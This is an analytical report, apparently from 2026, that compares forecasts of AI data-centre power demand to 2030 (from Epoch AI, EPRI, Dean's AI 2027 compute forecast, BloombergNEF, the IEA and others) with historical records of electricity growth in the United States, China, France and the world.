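Developers are unlikely to complete everything they planned for 2026. In August 2025, they expected to finish 64 GW in 2025, according to EIA's *U.S. developers report half of new electric generating capacity will come from* (2025), but they completed 11 GW less. Goodlede's *Utility-Scale Solar Led US Power Plant Additions in First Half of 2026* (2026) reports that they completed 11.5 GW of solar, 8.2 GW of batteries and 2.7 GW of fossil-fuel plants from January to June 2026. The solar completed was only about a quarter of the amount planned for the year.

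More plants usually open in the second half of the year, partly because developers aim for year-end deadlines. In 2025 they completed 12 GW of solar by June and 27 GW by December. If 2026 followed the same pattern, solar additions would reach about 26 GW. Even with all the planned wind and gas, the United States would add about 44 GW of generating capacity that year, less than the record set in 2002.

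Batteries are closer to their target. The fleet grew from 43.6 GW at the end of 2025 (EIA, 2026) to 55.7 GW at the end of September 2026 (Joule Post, *US Battery Storage Capacity Reaches 55.7 GW*, 2026). That increase of 12.1 GW in nine months is half of what developers had planned for the whole year. They hope to connect another 6 GW in December.

Some reports, such as North American Clean Energy's *During the Past Year, Renewables & Battery Storage Added 61.3-GW* (2026), suggest that the United States passed the 2002 record in the twelve months to May 2026. EIA's table of large plants shows a smaller increase in renewables and batteries, about 48 GW over eleven of those months. Most of the difference is probably small-scale solar, which that table excludes. Both figures include about 16 GW of batteries.

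Retirements have mattered more in the United States than in China. According to EIA's *What's New for the Electric Power Annual 2024*, American developers opened 50.5 GW of capacity in 2024 and owners closed 9.0 GW, a net gain of 41 GW. The closures included 4.0 GW of coal and 4.3 GW of gas, which can run at night, while the largest additions were solar and batteries. Owners closed much less in 2025, when the net gain was about 50 GW, or 35 GW without batteries.

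### The largest rises in American generation

American generation rose by 175 TWh in 2010, or an average of 20 GW, the largest increase in a single year. The increase was entirely a rebound, since output had fallen by 169 TWh in the recession year of 2009 and remained below its 2007 level even after the recovery. EIA's *Annual Energy Review 2011* shows an apparently larger increase of 260 TWh in 1989, but EIA began counting independent producers and more industrial plants that year, so the 1989 total is not comparable with the 1988 total.

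Among years that followed a year of growth, 1988 had the largest increase in American generation, at 132 TWh, or an average of 15 GW over the year. Generation rose slightly more in 2018, by about 144 TWh, or 16 GW, after mild weather had reduced it in 2017. In the 2021 rebound from the pandemic, it rose by only about 100 TWh, or 11 GW.

Growth since 2023 has come close to the 1988 figure. US generation rose 2.8 per cent to a record 4,430 TWh in 2025, according to EIA data reported in Wiseman's *EIA: U.S. Sets New Record for Net Power Generation in 2025* (2026). The article, written for IIR News Intelligence, attributes much of the increase in demand to data centres. Generation grew by about 121 TWh, or 14 GW, after a similar rise of 3 per cent in 2024. Growth averaged 11 GW a year from 1965 to 1970 and 10 GW a year from 1995 to 2000.

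New plants were only part of the reason output grew so much in 2025. Coal generation rose from 652 to 735 TWh, according to EIA's *Total Electric Power Industry Summary Statistics, 2025 and 2024*, an increase equal to about two-thirds of the net national growth. Coal capacity fell by more than 4 GW that year, but owners ran the remaining plants at nearly half of capacity on average, up from a little over 40 per cent the year before. A power system with idle plants can raise output faster than it adds capacity, but only until those plants are fully used.

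### The world record

World electricity use rose more in 2021 than in any other year on record, as factories and offices reopened. Ember, a research group that compiles national electricity statistics, estimated the increase at about 1,400 TWh, or roughly 160 GW of average output. The International Energy Agency put it above 1,500 TWh, or roughly 170 GW. World electricity output had stagnated or fallen slightly in 2020, depending on the source, so the average increase over the two years was only about 80 GW a year.

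The largest annual rise in world electricity demand outside a recovery came in 2024. Ember estimated that demand grew by 4 per cent, or about 1,170 TWh, an average of 134 GW over the year. It attributed nearly a fifth of the increase to greater use of air conditioning during heatwaves. China accounted for more than half of the growth.

China and the United States together added about 580 GW of generating capacity in 2025, excluding batteries. The world total was higher because many other countries also built solar and wind farms.

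### France's nuclear programme

Solar and wind farms dominate recent records. Among low-carbon plants that can run day and night, France's nuclear fleet is the outstanding build-out relative to a country's size. France depended heavily on imported oil for its electricity when the 1973 oil shock hit. In March 1974, Prime Minister Pierre Messmer announced a plan to build many reactors. The state utility, Électricité de France, connected 54 of them between 1977 and 1993, repeating a few standard designs.

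The first reactors ordered under the plan reached the grid in 1980, six years after the announcement. French nuclear output rose from about 61 TWh in 1980 to 254 TWh in 1986, an average increase of 32 TWh a year, or 3.7 GW of continuous output, from roughly 5 GW of new reactors a year. The largest annual increase, in 1984, was about 47 TWh, or 5.4 GW.

Total French generation grew by only about 100 TWh over those six years, because the reactors also replaced oil and coal plants. The programme is therefore better evidence of how quickly a country has built firm supply than of how quickly it has expanded its whole power system.

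In absolute terms, the United States added nuclear output faster than France in the same decade. American nuclear output rose by 199 TWh between 1984 and 1988, or 5.7 GW a year, including a jump of 8.2 GW in 1988, according to the EIA. But the American population was more than four times as large, and France added nearly 600 kilowatt-hours of nuclear electricity per person each year, almost three times the American rate.

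If the United States matched the French rate per person today, it would add about 23 GW of average output a year. Scaling by electricity use instead gives 63 GW, an eighth of current American output, since France's yearly nuclear additions equalled about an eighth of its total output in 1980. The lower figure is the more reasonable comparison, because the workers and factories available to build reactors depend more on a country's size than on how much electricity it already uses.

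### The fastest sustained growth

Growth rates in the United States were once far higher. Generation rose from 334 TWh in 1950 to 1,535 TWh in 1970, an average of 7.9 per cent a year, as homes acquired air conditioners and electric appliances and industry expanded. This growth added less than 7 GW a year on average because the system was much smaller. Growth of 7.9 per cent on today's output would add 40 GW a year, twice the record.

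China's generation grew faster still, from about 1,360 TWh in 2000 to 4,210 TWh in 2010, or 12 per cent a year. That growth added 33 GW of average output each year. Rapid growth in heavy industry drove the demand, and coal plants met most of it.

South Korea probably had the fastest long-run growth in generation of any economy that is now large. Its generation rose from about 9 TWh in 1970 to 108 TWh in 1990, an average of 13 per cent a year. In 1970, though, the whole country used about 1 GW, roughly what the largest AI data centre needs now, so a few power stations could double the system. The same growth rate in today's United States would require 66 GW of additional output in the first year and more each year after.

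### Yardsticks in gigawatts per year

The main measure for a load that runs day and night is the record rise in output, which is 20 GW a year for the United States, 86 GW for China and about 170 GW for the world. All three records were set during rebounds from a recession or the pandemic. In years without such a rebound, the records are 15, 72 and 134 GW, respectively. The potential output of new plants is a more generous measure. Its record for the United States is 52 GW, from the gas plants added in 2002.

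The table excludes batteries throughout. A dash means that the entry does not apply or that no comparable figure is available.

| Yardstick, GW per year | Capacity added | Potential output of new plants | Recorded rise in output |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 2002, peak of the gas boom | 58 | 52 | 14 |
| United States, 2000–2010, net yearly average | 23 | – | 3.7 |
| United States, 2025 | 38 | 13 | 14 |
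| United States, 2026, as planned | 62 | 20 | – |
| United States, 2010, record rise (rebound) | – | – | 20 |
| United States, 1988, best year without a rebound | – | – | 15 |
| China, 2025, record capacity | 543 | 120 | 56 |
| China, 2021, record rise (partly a rebound) | – | – | 86 |
| China, 2024, best year without a rebound | 429 | 90 | 72 |
| World, 2021, record rise (rebound) | – | – | 160–170 |
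| World, 2024, best year without a rebound | – | – | 134 |
| World, 2025 | over 580 | – | – |
| France, 1980–1986, nuclear only, yearly average | 5 | – | 3.7 |
| French nuclear rate scaled to the US population | 31 | – | 23 |

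## Epoch AI's projections for 2030

Epoch AI's projections for 2030 range from a few gigawatts for one training run to 100 GW for all AI in the United States. To meet most of them, the country would need to add less power each year than it did in its record year.

### The 2024 supply model

Epoch AI estimated that a single campus could have 1 to 5 GW of power by 2030, relying more on announced plans than on calculation. The low end is close to Amazon's contract for up to 960 MW from a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. The high end is the size of a campus that OpenAI and Microsoft had reportedly discussed. The head of NextEra, the largest American utility, had said that sites for 1 GW existed but that finding one for 5 GW would be hard.

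Building a dedicated power station would not help much by 2030. Epoch AI found that only two American plants above 3 GW had been built since 2000, and one of them, in Florida, took five years from permit to completion. A larger campus would have to draw on the local grid, and Epoch AI doubted that any local grid could spare more than 10 GW. It expected all the data centres in Northern Virginia, the largest cluster in the country, to need about that much by 2030.

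A developer can get more power by training one model at data centres in several regions. Epoch AI estimated this supply in five steps:

- all US data centres in 2024 = 20 GW average use ÷ 40–60% load = 33–50 GW, taken as 40 GW
- all US data centres in 2030 = 40 GW × 1.15⁶ ≈ 90 GW
- data centres not used for AI in 2030 = 37 GW × 1.08⁶ ≈ 60 GW
- AI data centres in 2030 = 90 − 60 = 30 GW
- one training run = 30 GW × 33% × 80% ≈ 8 GW

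The 33 per cent is Google's estimated share of the world's AI chips, the largest of any company. The 80 per cent is the share of its chips a company could use for training. Epoch AI assumed that the computing used for training grows fourfold a year and that serving last year's models takes as much computing as training them did, so a company would need one chip for serving for every four it uses for training.

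The result, 8 GW, is a little more than the 6 GW that Epoch AI expected the largest training run of 2030 to need. After allowing for uncertainty in every input, Epoch AI estimated an 80 per cent chance that the true figure is between 2 and 45 GW.

The growth rate of all data centres affects the projections most. The table changes one assumption at a time, using the ranges Epoch AI considered plausible. The first row is slightly above 30 GW and 8 GW because it leaves out Epoch AI's rounding.

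| Assumption changed | Range | US AI power in 2030 | One training run |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 34 GW | 9 GW |
| Yearly growth of all US data centres | 10–30% | 12–134 GW | 3–35 GW |
| Share of AI power one run can use | 16–40% | 34 GW | 5–14 GW |
| US data-centre capacity in 2024 | 33–50 GW | 29–41 GW | 7–11 GW |
| Yearly growth of non-AI data centres | 11–8% | 23–34 GW | 6–9 GW |

Total growth has so much influence because AI capacity is what remains after subtracting the other data centres. Raising total growth from 15 to 16 per cent a year adds 5 GW by 2030, which is only 5 per cent more data-centre capacity but 15 per cent more AI capacity. Changing two inputs together reproduces both ends of Epoch AI's range. Growth of 10 per cent with a 16 per cent share gives 2 GW, and growth of 30 per cent with a share of about a third gives 45 GW.

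The central estimate for AI already looks too low. It has American AI growing from 3 GW at the end of 2023 to 30 GW in 2030, which implies about 6.5 GW at the end of 2025. Epoch AI later counted about 30 GW worldwide at that date. If half to three-quarters of that was in the United States, American AI had 15 to 22 GW.

Ordinary data centres have also grown much more slowly than the 8 per cent a year the model assumed. Gartner (2026) puts growth in electricity use by conventional servers worldwide at 0.9 per cent in 2025 and 1.2 per cent in 2026. Tom's Hardware reports that non-AI demand in the United States has grown only marginally. If non-AI capacity grew by 2 per cent a year, it would reach about 42 GW in 2030. AI would then have about 50 GW instead of 30 GW, even if total capacity grew no faster, and one run could use 13 GW.

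### The 2025 study with EPRI and the 2026 revision

In their August 2025 study, Epoch AI and EPRI projected that the largest training run of 2030 would need 4 to 16 GW, up from about 100 MW in early 2025. The range comes from a simulation that repeatedly sampled yearly growth rates of 3.6-fold to 4.9-fold for computing, 33 to 52 per cent for hardware efficiency and 10 to 20 per cent for run length. Epoch AI notes in its summary that companies had already announced data centres consistent with the lower end. In the study, the two organisations write that it is unclear whether 10 GW runs will be feasible by 2030, even across several sites.

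Two months later, Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* outlined a 10 GW training run spread over about a dozen sites thousands of kilometres apart. Epoch AI expected developers to build multi-gigawatt campuses before trying such a run.

For all American AI, the study projected growth from 5 GW in 2025 to more than 50 GW in 2030. It compared four ways of extrapolating:

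- The power needed by installed Nvidia chips had been growing 64 per cent a year, after allowing for better efficiency. Continuing at that rate gives 60 GW.
- Chip production growing 70 per cent a year gives 70 GW.
- Spending by the largest cloud companies growing 40 per cent a year, with a constant amount of power per dollar, gives 50 GW.
- The same spending growing only 5 per cent a year, as Bloomberg Intelligence forecast, gives 30 GW.

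AI's power demand grows sixfold even on the slowest path, because 2025 spending was already enough to buy about 10 GW of capacity worldwide each year.

All four paths start from 10 GW worldwide and place half of AI's power in the United States. The starting figure dates from around the beginning of 2025, and capacity had roughly tripled by the end of that year. The American share may also be too low. EPRI cites a survey of large AI clusters that found 75 per cent of their computing performance in the United States. With that share, the two fastest paths would reach 90 and 105 GW.

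In July 2026, Ostrovsky doubled Epoch AI's 2030 figure for American AI to 100 GW, close to the average of 120 GW that all of American industry used in 2025. Ostrovsky says data centres' power needs are roughly doubling every year and will reach 100 GW if the trend continues. But American AI was already at between 15 and 22 GW at the end of 2025, so reaching 100 GW five years later takes growth of only 35 to 46 per cent a year. Doubling every year would lead to 480 GW, even starting from 15 GW.

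### A nationalised project

Epoch AI has also considered what would happen if the US government took over the country's AI computing. Berg and Ho's *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?* (2025) assumes spending of about $244 billion a year, the same share of the economy as NASA received at the peak of the Apollo programme. It estimates the project would have 27 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2027 and need 7.4 GW to run them. Developers already planned to open 8.8 GW of new gas capacity in 2027, so Berg and Ho concluded that power would hold the project back less than chips would.

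The power figure is probably too low. It allows only 274 W per H100-equivalent, less than half the 620 W implied by Dean's forecast for the same date. At 620 W, the project would need about 17 GW, nearly twice the planned gas capacity.

Adding 7.4 GW over two and a half years means adding about 3 GW a year, a precedent ratio of 0.15. The higher figure gives a ratio of 0.3. The effect on national demand could be even smaller, because Berg and Ho found that the spending roughly matched what American companies would buy from Nvidia if sales stayed on trend. A national project would mainly gather these chips in one organisation, and the hard part would be powering them in one place. A 17 GW site would need the equivalent of 11 per cent of Texas's generating capacity of about 155 GW, or 35 per cent of Pennsylvania's 48 GW or so.

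### Yearly additions and precedent ratios

The table below divides each of Epoch AI's figures by the American output record of 20 GW, assuming full load. The last two columns show the final year before 2030 if demand grows by a constant percentage each year.

| Figure for the United States | Growth | Average addition, GW per year | Precedent ratio | Addition in the last year, GW | Precedent ratio |
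|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 report, one run, central | 0.03 to 8 GW | 1.3 | 0.07 | 5 | 0.2 |
| 2024 report, one run, top | 0.03 to 45 GW | 7.5 | 0.4 | 32 | 1.6 |
| 2024 report, all AI | 3 to 30 GW | 4.5 | 0.2 | 10 | 0.5 |
| 2024 report, all data centres | 40 to 90 GW | 8 | 0.4 | 11 | 0.6 |
| 2024 report, all data centres at 30% growth | 40 to 193 GW | 26 | 1.3 | 45 | 2.2 |
| 2025 study, one run, top | 0.1 to 16 GW | 3 | 0.16 | 10 | 0.5 |
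| 2025 study, all AI | 5 to 50 GW | 9 | 0.45 | 18 | 0.9 |
| 2025 study, all AI, fastest path | 5 to 70 GW | 13 | 0.65 | 29 | 1.4 |
| 2026 revision, all AI | 15–22 to 100 GW | 16–17 | 0.8 | 26–32 | 1.3–1.6 |

Averaged over the whole period, only growth of 30 per cent a year in all data centres exceeds the record. Epoch AI described growth of 10 to 30 per cent a year as achievable, though it never published 193 GW as a forecast. A 45 GW training run would need growth near the top of that range. In the final year, the 45 GW run, the 70 GW path and the 2026 revision also exceed the record.

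The excess is modest and depends on the load. Epoch AI estimates that AI data centres run at an average load of 60 to 80 per cent. At that load, the 2026 revision would require 16 to 25 GW of extra output in its last year, a ratio of 0.8 to 1.3. No figure in the table exceeds the 52 GW that the gas plants built in 2002 could have supplied.

Worldwide, the projected growth is even further below the record. An increase in AI power from 10 GW to 100 GW would add 18 GW a year, about a tenth of the record rise in world electricity output.

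### Other forecasters' figures for all data centres

In 2026, several organisations published or updated forecasts for 2030. These forecasts include ordinary data centres as well as AI, and their headline figures cover different territories and are in different units.

The International Energy Agency's (IEA) *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* projects that data centres worldwide will use 950 TWh in 2030, up from 485 TWh in 2025, equivalent to average outputs of 108 and 55 GW. Electricity use by AI-focused data centres is projected to triple over the period. Our World in Data's *How much energy do data centers and artificial intelligence use?* estimates that by 2030 they will use about as much as all other data centres, or roughly 54 GW. Epoch AI and EPRI projected 100 GW of AI capacity worldwide, which would average 60 to 80 GW at a load of 60 to 80 per cent, somewhat more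 than the IEA expects.

The IEA's 2025 report projected that US data centres would use 426 TWh in 2030, an average of 49 GW, according to Mytton's *AI data center energy in 2026*. In a newer forecast, reported in Axios' *Data centers dominate rising U.S. power demand growth* (2026), the IEA expects US electricity demand to grow 2 per cent a year until 2030, with data centres responsible for about half of the increase, or about 5 GW a year.

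Gartner projects that data centres worldwide will need over 1,200 TWh of energy and 290 GW of power in 2030. Since 1,200 TWh over a year is an average of 137 GW, Gartner evidently expects data centres to use a little under half of their peak power on average. Comparing 290 GW with a record for electricity output would therefore roughly double the apparent difficulty. Applying it to the United States would be a larger error, because the country accounts for only 36 per cent of data-centre consumption in 2026.

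*Six Things to Know About BNEF's New US Data Center Capacity Outlook* (2026), by the energy research firm BloombergNEF, forecasts that data centres in the United States will have 118 GW of installed capacity in 2030. According to Axios' *Future of Energy* (2026), the same forecast has them using about 12 per cent of American power that year. If total generation grows by 2 per cent a year from 4,430 TWh in 2025, that would be an average of about 67 GW. The data centres would therefore run at about 57 per cent of capacity, although news reports have described the 118 GW as demand.

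Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (2026) projects that data centres will use 11.8 per cent of American electricity in 2030 (range 9.5 to 15.3 per cent). On the same assumption about total generation, that is 66 GW (range 53 to 85 GW). The current share is roughly 4.5 per cent, or 23 GW, according to Marshall's *US data centers’ electricity use could double by 2030, DOE lab says* (2026).

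Two more American forecasts show how widely the estimates vary. EPRI's *Powering Intelligence 2026* (2026) projects that data centres will use 9 to 17 per cent of US electricity, which Mytton lists as 383 to 793 TWh. S&P Global reports an estimate that data centres, including those that mine cryptocurrency, will need 183 GW of grid power in 2030, up from 64 GW in 2025. The 2025 figure must refer to peak power or capacity, because a constant 64 GW would consume 564 TWh in a year, almost exactly what Gartner expects the world's data centres to use in 2026.

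The table converts each forecast to average output and divides it by the record for the territory it covers, 170 GW for the world and 20 GW for the United States. S&P Global's figure assumes a load of 50 per cent.

| Forecast for all data centres | Territory | Published for 2030 | Average output in 2030 | Average addition, GW per year | Precedent ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IEA, 2026 | World | 950 TWh | 108 GW | 11 | 0.06 |
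| Gartner, 2026 | World | over 1,200 TWh | 137 GW | 17 | 0.1 |
| IEA, 2025 | United States | 426 TWh | 49 GW | 5 | 0.2 |
| BloombergNEF, 2026 | United States | 118 GW capacity | 67 GW | 7 | 0.4 |
| Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, 2026 | United States | 9.5–15.3% of electricity | 53–85 GW | 6–13 | 0.3–0.6 |
| EPRI, 2026 | United States | 9–17% of electricity | 44–91 GW | 4–12 | 0.2–0.6 |
| S&P Global, 2026 | United States | 183 GW peak | 92 GW | 12 | 0.6 |

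Every ratio is below 1, and Epoch AI's 2025 projection falls within the range of these forecasts. Its 50 GW of American AI capacity would draw 30 to 40 GW on average. Other American data centres use about 16 GW today, which brings the total to 46 to 56 GW. The 2026 revision is nearer the top of the range. Its 100 GW of AI capacity, plus today's other data centres, would draw 76 to 96 GW on average. That is above Berkeley Lab's central estimate and could exceed its highest.

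Most forecasters have raised their projections. BloombergNEF raised its 2030 figure by 52 per cent in seven months, and EPRI's new range is 60 per cent above its previous one. S&P Global's analysts had expected data centres to need 58 GW by the end of 2025, but they needed 64 GW. The IEA, however, left its central projection almost unchanged and thinks shortages of chips, grid connections and equipment have made faster growth before 2030 less likely.

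Some of the upward revisions rest on announced projects. BloombergNEF's largest reason for raising its forecast was that developers had announced another 101 GW of American projects since December 2025. Mytton warns that announcements are closer to claims on future power than to consumption, and EPRI's estimates vary with how many projects are completed. According to *Powering Intelligence 2026 FAQs* (2026), EPRI's low case includes most projects under construction and a quarter of those in advanced planning. The medium case includes all projects under construction, three-quarters of those in advanced planning and a tenth of those in early planning, which raises data centres' share of electricity from 9 to 13 per cent.

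BloombergNEF also made a projection based on expected deliveries of AI chips instead of construction projects. The chip-based figure for 2030 is about 160 GW, which Utility Dive reports is 42 GW higher than the project-based one. At the same 57 per cent load, that would add about 12 GW of average output a year, for a ratio of 0.6.

BloombergNEF compared its forecast with past grid connections instead of past generation. Even if utilities connected data centres at a record pace every year for a decade, supply would fall 19 GW short of the 194 GW BloombergNEF forecasts for 2035, according to Tom's Hardware's *Data centers forecast to use 20% of US power by 2035*. By that measure, connecting data centres to the grid would be harder than generating their electricity.

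### Epoch AI's 100 GW threshold

Epoch AI argued in 2024 that developers could afford to build the power plants they needed, but that building beyond about 100 GW would require "unprecedented effort".

Building enough gas plants to supply 100 GW has a precedent. It would take about 111 GW of capacity, and the gas boom added 166 GW between 2000 and 2005. Epoch AI cites this boom as evidence that the country can add several dozen gigawatts a year.

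The threshold is closer to the record for output. Adding 100 GW of average output between 2024 and 2030 would take 17 GW a year for six years. The United States has exceeded that rate only in the 2010 rebound. The required rate is 1.5 times the 11 GW a year the country sustained from 1965 to 1970, and it excludes any growth in demand from homes, factories or electric cars.

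## AI 2027's data centres and the forecasts that extend it to 2031

To match the forecast behind *AI 2027*, the United States would have to power about 27 GW of additional AI chips in 2027, slightly more than American electricity output has ever risen in one year. The projections for 2030 and 2031 that build on the forecast would require American supply to grow at two to three and a half times its record rate for five or six years in a row.

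### From 5 GW to 62 GW

Dean forecasts how many AI chips the world will have at the end of each year and how much power they will need.

| End of year | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI chips, million H100-equivalents | 4 | 8.5 | 18 | 40 | 100 |
| Total AI power, GW | 5 | 9 | 15 | 29 | 62 |
| Added during the year, GW | – | 4 | 6 | 14 | 33 |

More than half of the 62 GW is added in 2027, the final year. Dean expects manufacturers to make the equivalent of 25 million H100-sized chips that year, each with 2.4 times the H100's performance. That comes to 60 million H100-equivalents, which need 33 GW at 550 W each.

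The number of chips depends mainly on the supply of high-bandwidth memory and on advanced packaging, which joins processors to memory. Dean expects capacity for both to double each year, then reduces the doubled figure by about a sixth because newer chips are harder to make. This leaves growth of about 65 per cent a year.

The scenario's account of AI progress hardly affects the result. Dean assumes that AI will help design better chips in 2027, which raises the performance multiple from 2.2 to 2.4. Without that help, production that year would still be 55 million H100-equivalents.

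Dean places 50 GW of the 2027 total in the United States and assigns 10 GW to the leading company. If the United States has the same share of the 33 GW added in 2027 as it has of the total, it would add about 27 GW that year.

### The 2027 addition against the records

The 33 GW is about a fifth of the record rise in world electricity output and about a quarter of the largest rise outside a recovery. It is only about 6 per cent of the generating capacity that China and the United States together added in 2025.

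The American figures are much closer to the limit of experience:

| Record for the United States | GW per year | Ratio for 27 GW |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity added, 2002 | 58 | 0.5 |
| Potential output of the gas plants added in 2002 | 52 | 0.5 |
| Rise in output, 2010 (rebound) | 20 | 1.4 |
| Rise in output, 1988 (best year without a rebound) | 15 | 1.8 |

The United States has therefore built enough generating capacity in one year to supply twice the added demand, but its electricity consumption has never grown by that much in a year.

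The ratio of 1.4 is somewhat too high because it compares one December with the next, while the generation records compare whole years. A data centre that opens in November uses little electricity that year. If we average the start and end of each year, American AI's power demand rises from about 18 GW in 2026 to about 38 GW in 2027. This increase of 20 GW equals the record, and the rest of the growth would appear in the statistics for 2028. The ratio would also fall, to between 0.8 and 1.1, if the data centres ran at the 60 to 80 per cent of capacity that Epoch AI estimates for AI data centres, because 27 GW of new facility power would then need 16 to 22 GW of output.

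The ratio could instead be higher if the chips are less efficient, since 550 W is at the low end of what Nvidia's Rubin chips are likely to need. At 680 W, the chips made in 2027 would need 41 GW worldwide and 34 GW in the United States, for a ratio of 1.7. If they were all GB200s, those in the United States would need about 54 GW, and the ratio would be 2.7.

New American power plants alone could not supply the growth in AI demand in the forecast. Dean expects American generating capacity to grow by 70 GW, from 1.28 TW in early 2025 to 1.35 TW by the end of 2027. The plants completed in 2025 and planned for 2026 could produce, on average, about a third of their capacity. With the same mix, 70 GW of new plants would supply about 23 GW, while American AI demand in the forecast grows by more than 40 GW from the end of 2024. Existing plants would have to run more hours to supply the remaining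 20 GW or so, plus any growth in demand from homes and factories. For comparison, American coal plants increased their average output by about 9 GW in 2025.

### Why 3.5 per cent becomes 10 per cent

Dean's 3.5 per cent makes the 50 GW load look easy to absorb, but it is a share of generating capacity. As a share of average output, the load is nearly three times as large:

- share of capacity = 50 ÷ 1,350 = 3.7%, or roughly Dean's figure
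- share of average output = 50 ÷ 506 = 9.9%

The 506 GW is the average rate of American generation in 2025, when the country produced 4,430 TWh. The leading company's 10 GW is 2 per cent of that average output, compared with 0.8 per cent of American generating capacity.

The ten per cent figure is the better guide to how much electricity AI would take from other users if supply did not grow. The capacity figure is somewhat useful, because many gas and coal plants stand idle for part of the year and could run more. But much of the 1,350 GW is wind and solar, whose output operators cannot raise at night or in calm weather.

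### Twice the forecast by the end of 2025

Dean forecast 15 GW for the end of 2025. Epoch AI estimates that all the AI chips sold by then would need about 30 GW. Dean's forecast of chip sales was nearly right, so the difference comes mostly from the power needed per chip.

At the 830 W each that Dean's totals imply, the extra chips account for only about 2 GW of the gap. Most of the remaining 13 GW seems to be overhead. Epoch AI multiplies the chips' own demand of about 12 GW, or 600 W per H100-equivalent, by 2.5 to allow for overhead, whereas Dean's 830 W is only 1.4 times that 600 W. He makes almost the same allowance for a single H100, which is rated at 700 W and to which he assigns 1,000 W of data-centre power. Most of the gap remains even with the lighter cooling allowance, which lowers Epoch AI's total to about 26 GW.

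Another uncertainty is that some of the chips sold in 2025 were not yet running by the end of the year. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that 16 million H100-equivalents were running by then if installation takes three months, or 12 million if it takes six. The cloud company CoreWeave reported in May 2025 that installation took about three months, and by the end of the year it reported that installation took weeks. However, Nvidia may record a sale before the cloud company receives the chips, so the full delay between sale and operation could be longer.

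Scaling the 30 GW in proportion gives about 24 GW of operating chips with a three-month delay and 18 GW with a six-month delay. Using the lighter cooling allowance as well reduces the 18 GW to about 16 GW, close to Dean's figure. The agreement would be partly luck, because this estimate has a third fewer chips than Dean forecast but much more power per chip.

The estimate also has smaller weaknesses. Epoch AI extrapolated part of the sales for the last quarter of 2025. It also left out minor manufacturers such as Groq and Cerebras, though it does not expect that including them would change the result much.

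The total power demand of the chips sold needs to grow by only 44 per cent a year to rise from 30 GW to 62 GW by December 2027, and recent growth has been much faster. If the total doubled in 2026, as Ostrovsky's trend suggests, it would reach about 60 GW a year earlier than Dean forecasts. Doubling again would add 60 GW in 2027. If 70 per cent of that were in the United States, the American addition would be 42 GW and the precedent ratio 2.1.

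Spending also points to an early arrival. Dean forecast that companies would spend $600 billion on AI data centres in 2026 and $1 trillion in 2027. Epoch AI wrote in May 2026 that capital spending on AI would approach an annual rate of $1 trillion that year. Epoch AI estimates that a gigawatt typically costs $30 billion, so $1 trillion would buy about 33 GW, the amount Dean expected the world to add in 2027.

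Other parts of *AI 2027* ran late. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in February that the scenario's quantitative measures were advancing at about 65 per cent of the forecast pace, and they raised their estimate to about 75 per cent in July. The project changed its timeline in November, when Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slowed down. The power forecast did not need revising each time, because Dean derived it from chip production.

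### The 10 GW company and OpenAI's plans

Dean's leading company is modelled on OpenAI, and his forecasts for it have so far been close to OpenAI's figures. He forecast that the company would have 1.6 million H100-equivalents around the end of 2025, about 9 per cent of a world total of 18 million. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had about 1.7 million. Dean put the company's computing costs for 2025 at $16 billion, as news organisations reported for OpenAI. For 2026 he forecast $40 billion, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, has testified that OpenAI will spend $50 billion.

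OpenAI's data-centre capacity roughly tripled each year from 0.2 GW at the end of 2023 to 0.6 GW in 2024 and 1.9 GW in 2025. According to Epoch AI, the company's internal forecast for 2027 is in the "low double-digit" gigawatts. To reach 12 GW, for example, capacity would need to grow only 2.5-fold a year. Some outside analysts expect OpenAI to have 5 or 6 GW by the end of 2026, which would put it on course for 12 GW.

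OpenAI's plan is at least as large as Dean's forecast, and probably larger. Dean's 10 GW includes cooling, while OpenAI's published capacity probably does not. If OpenAI's internal forecast of 12 GW also excludes cooling, it would mean 14 to 17 GW of facility power.

If one company went from 5 or 6 GW to 12 GW in 2027, it would add 7 to 10 GW of facility power once cooling is included. If all of that were in the United States, it would equal 40 to 50% of the country's record rise in electricity output. France's nuclear programme added 5.4 GW of output in its best year.

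Some of a company's growth, however, requires no new electricity. Dean expects the leading company's computing to grow 40-fold from the end of 2024 to the end of 2027, about tenfold because the world will have more chips and fourfold because the company will have a larger share of them. The increase in share moves electricity demand from one user to another. In 2026, for instance, Anthropic agreed to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1 data centre, which had the equivalent of about 300,000 H100s and was already connected to the grid.

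Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic and OpenAI together used 15 to 20 per cent of the world's operating AI chips at the end of 2025. They can grow faster than total supply for several more years by taking a larger share of it. Adding up individual companies' power plans and treating the sum as new demand would count some chips twice.

### The mistaken 70 GW objection

In an objection to *AI 2027* published in an online newsletter, Friedman mistakenly attributes 100 million H100-equivalents and 70 GW of continuous demand to OpenBrain, the scenario's fictional leading company. Dean forecasts that many H100-equivalents for the whole world at the end of 2027. OpenBrain has 15 to 20 million, which need 8 to 12 GW at 550 to 620 W each, in line with Dean's figure of 10 GW.

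The mistake multiplies OpenBrain's demand by seven, from 2 per cent of American electricity output to 14 per cent, which is enough to make the scenario look physically absurd.

A reader pointed out the error in a comment on Friedman's article but gave figures that were too low for the end of the year. The reader gave 80 million chips worldwide and 14 million for OpenBrain, which are Dean's figures for August to December 2027. The reader also put OpenBrain's power at 5.4 GW, just over half of the 10 GW in Dean's summary.

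An estimate of 70 GW would have been reasonable for the whole world. It is slightly above Dean's 62 GW and slightly below the range of 74 to 116 GW that his chip forecast implies with more realistic overhead.

### 435 GW by 2030 and 373 GW by 2031

Dean's published forecast ends in 2027. Europe 2031, a scenario about Europe's position in AI, reports most of the longer projections. It cites a 2025 estimate by the AI Futures Project that AI worldwide would reach 435 GW by 2030, and links the figure to one of the project's spreadsheets.

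The figure of 435 GW is difficult to reconcile with Dean's text. Reaching it from 62 GW at the end of 2027 would take growth of 91 per cent a year for three years. Yet Dean expects growth in chip production to slow after 2027, from 65 per cent a year to about 25 per cent, because AI would by then use a large part of the most advanced factories' capacity.

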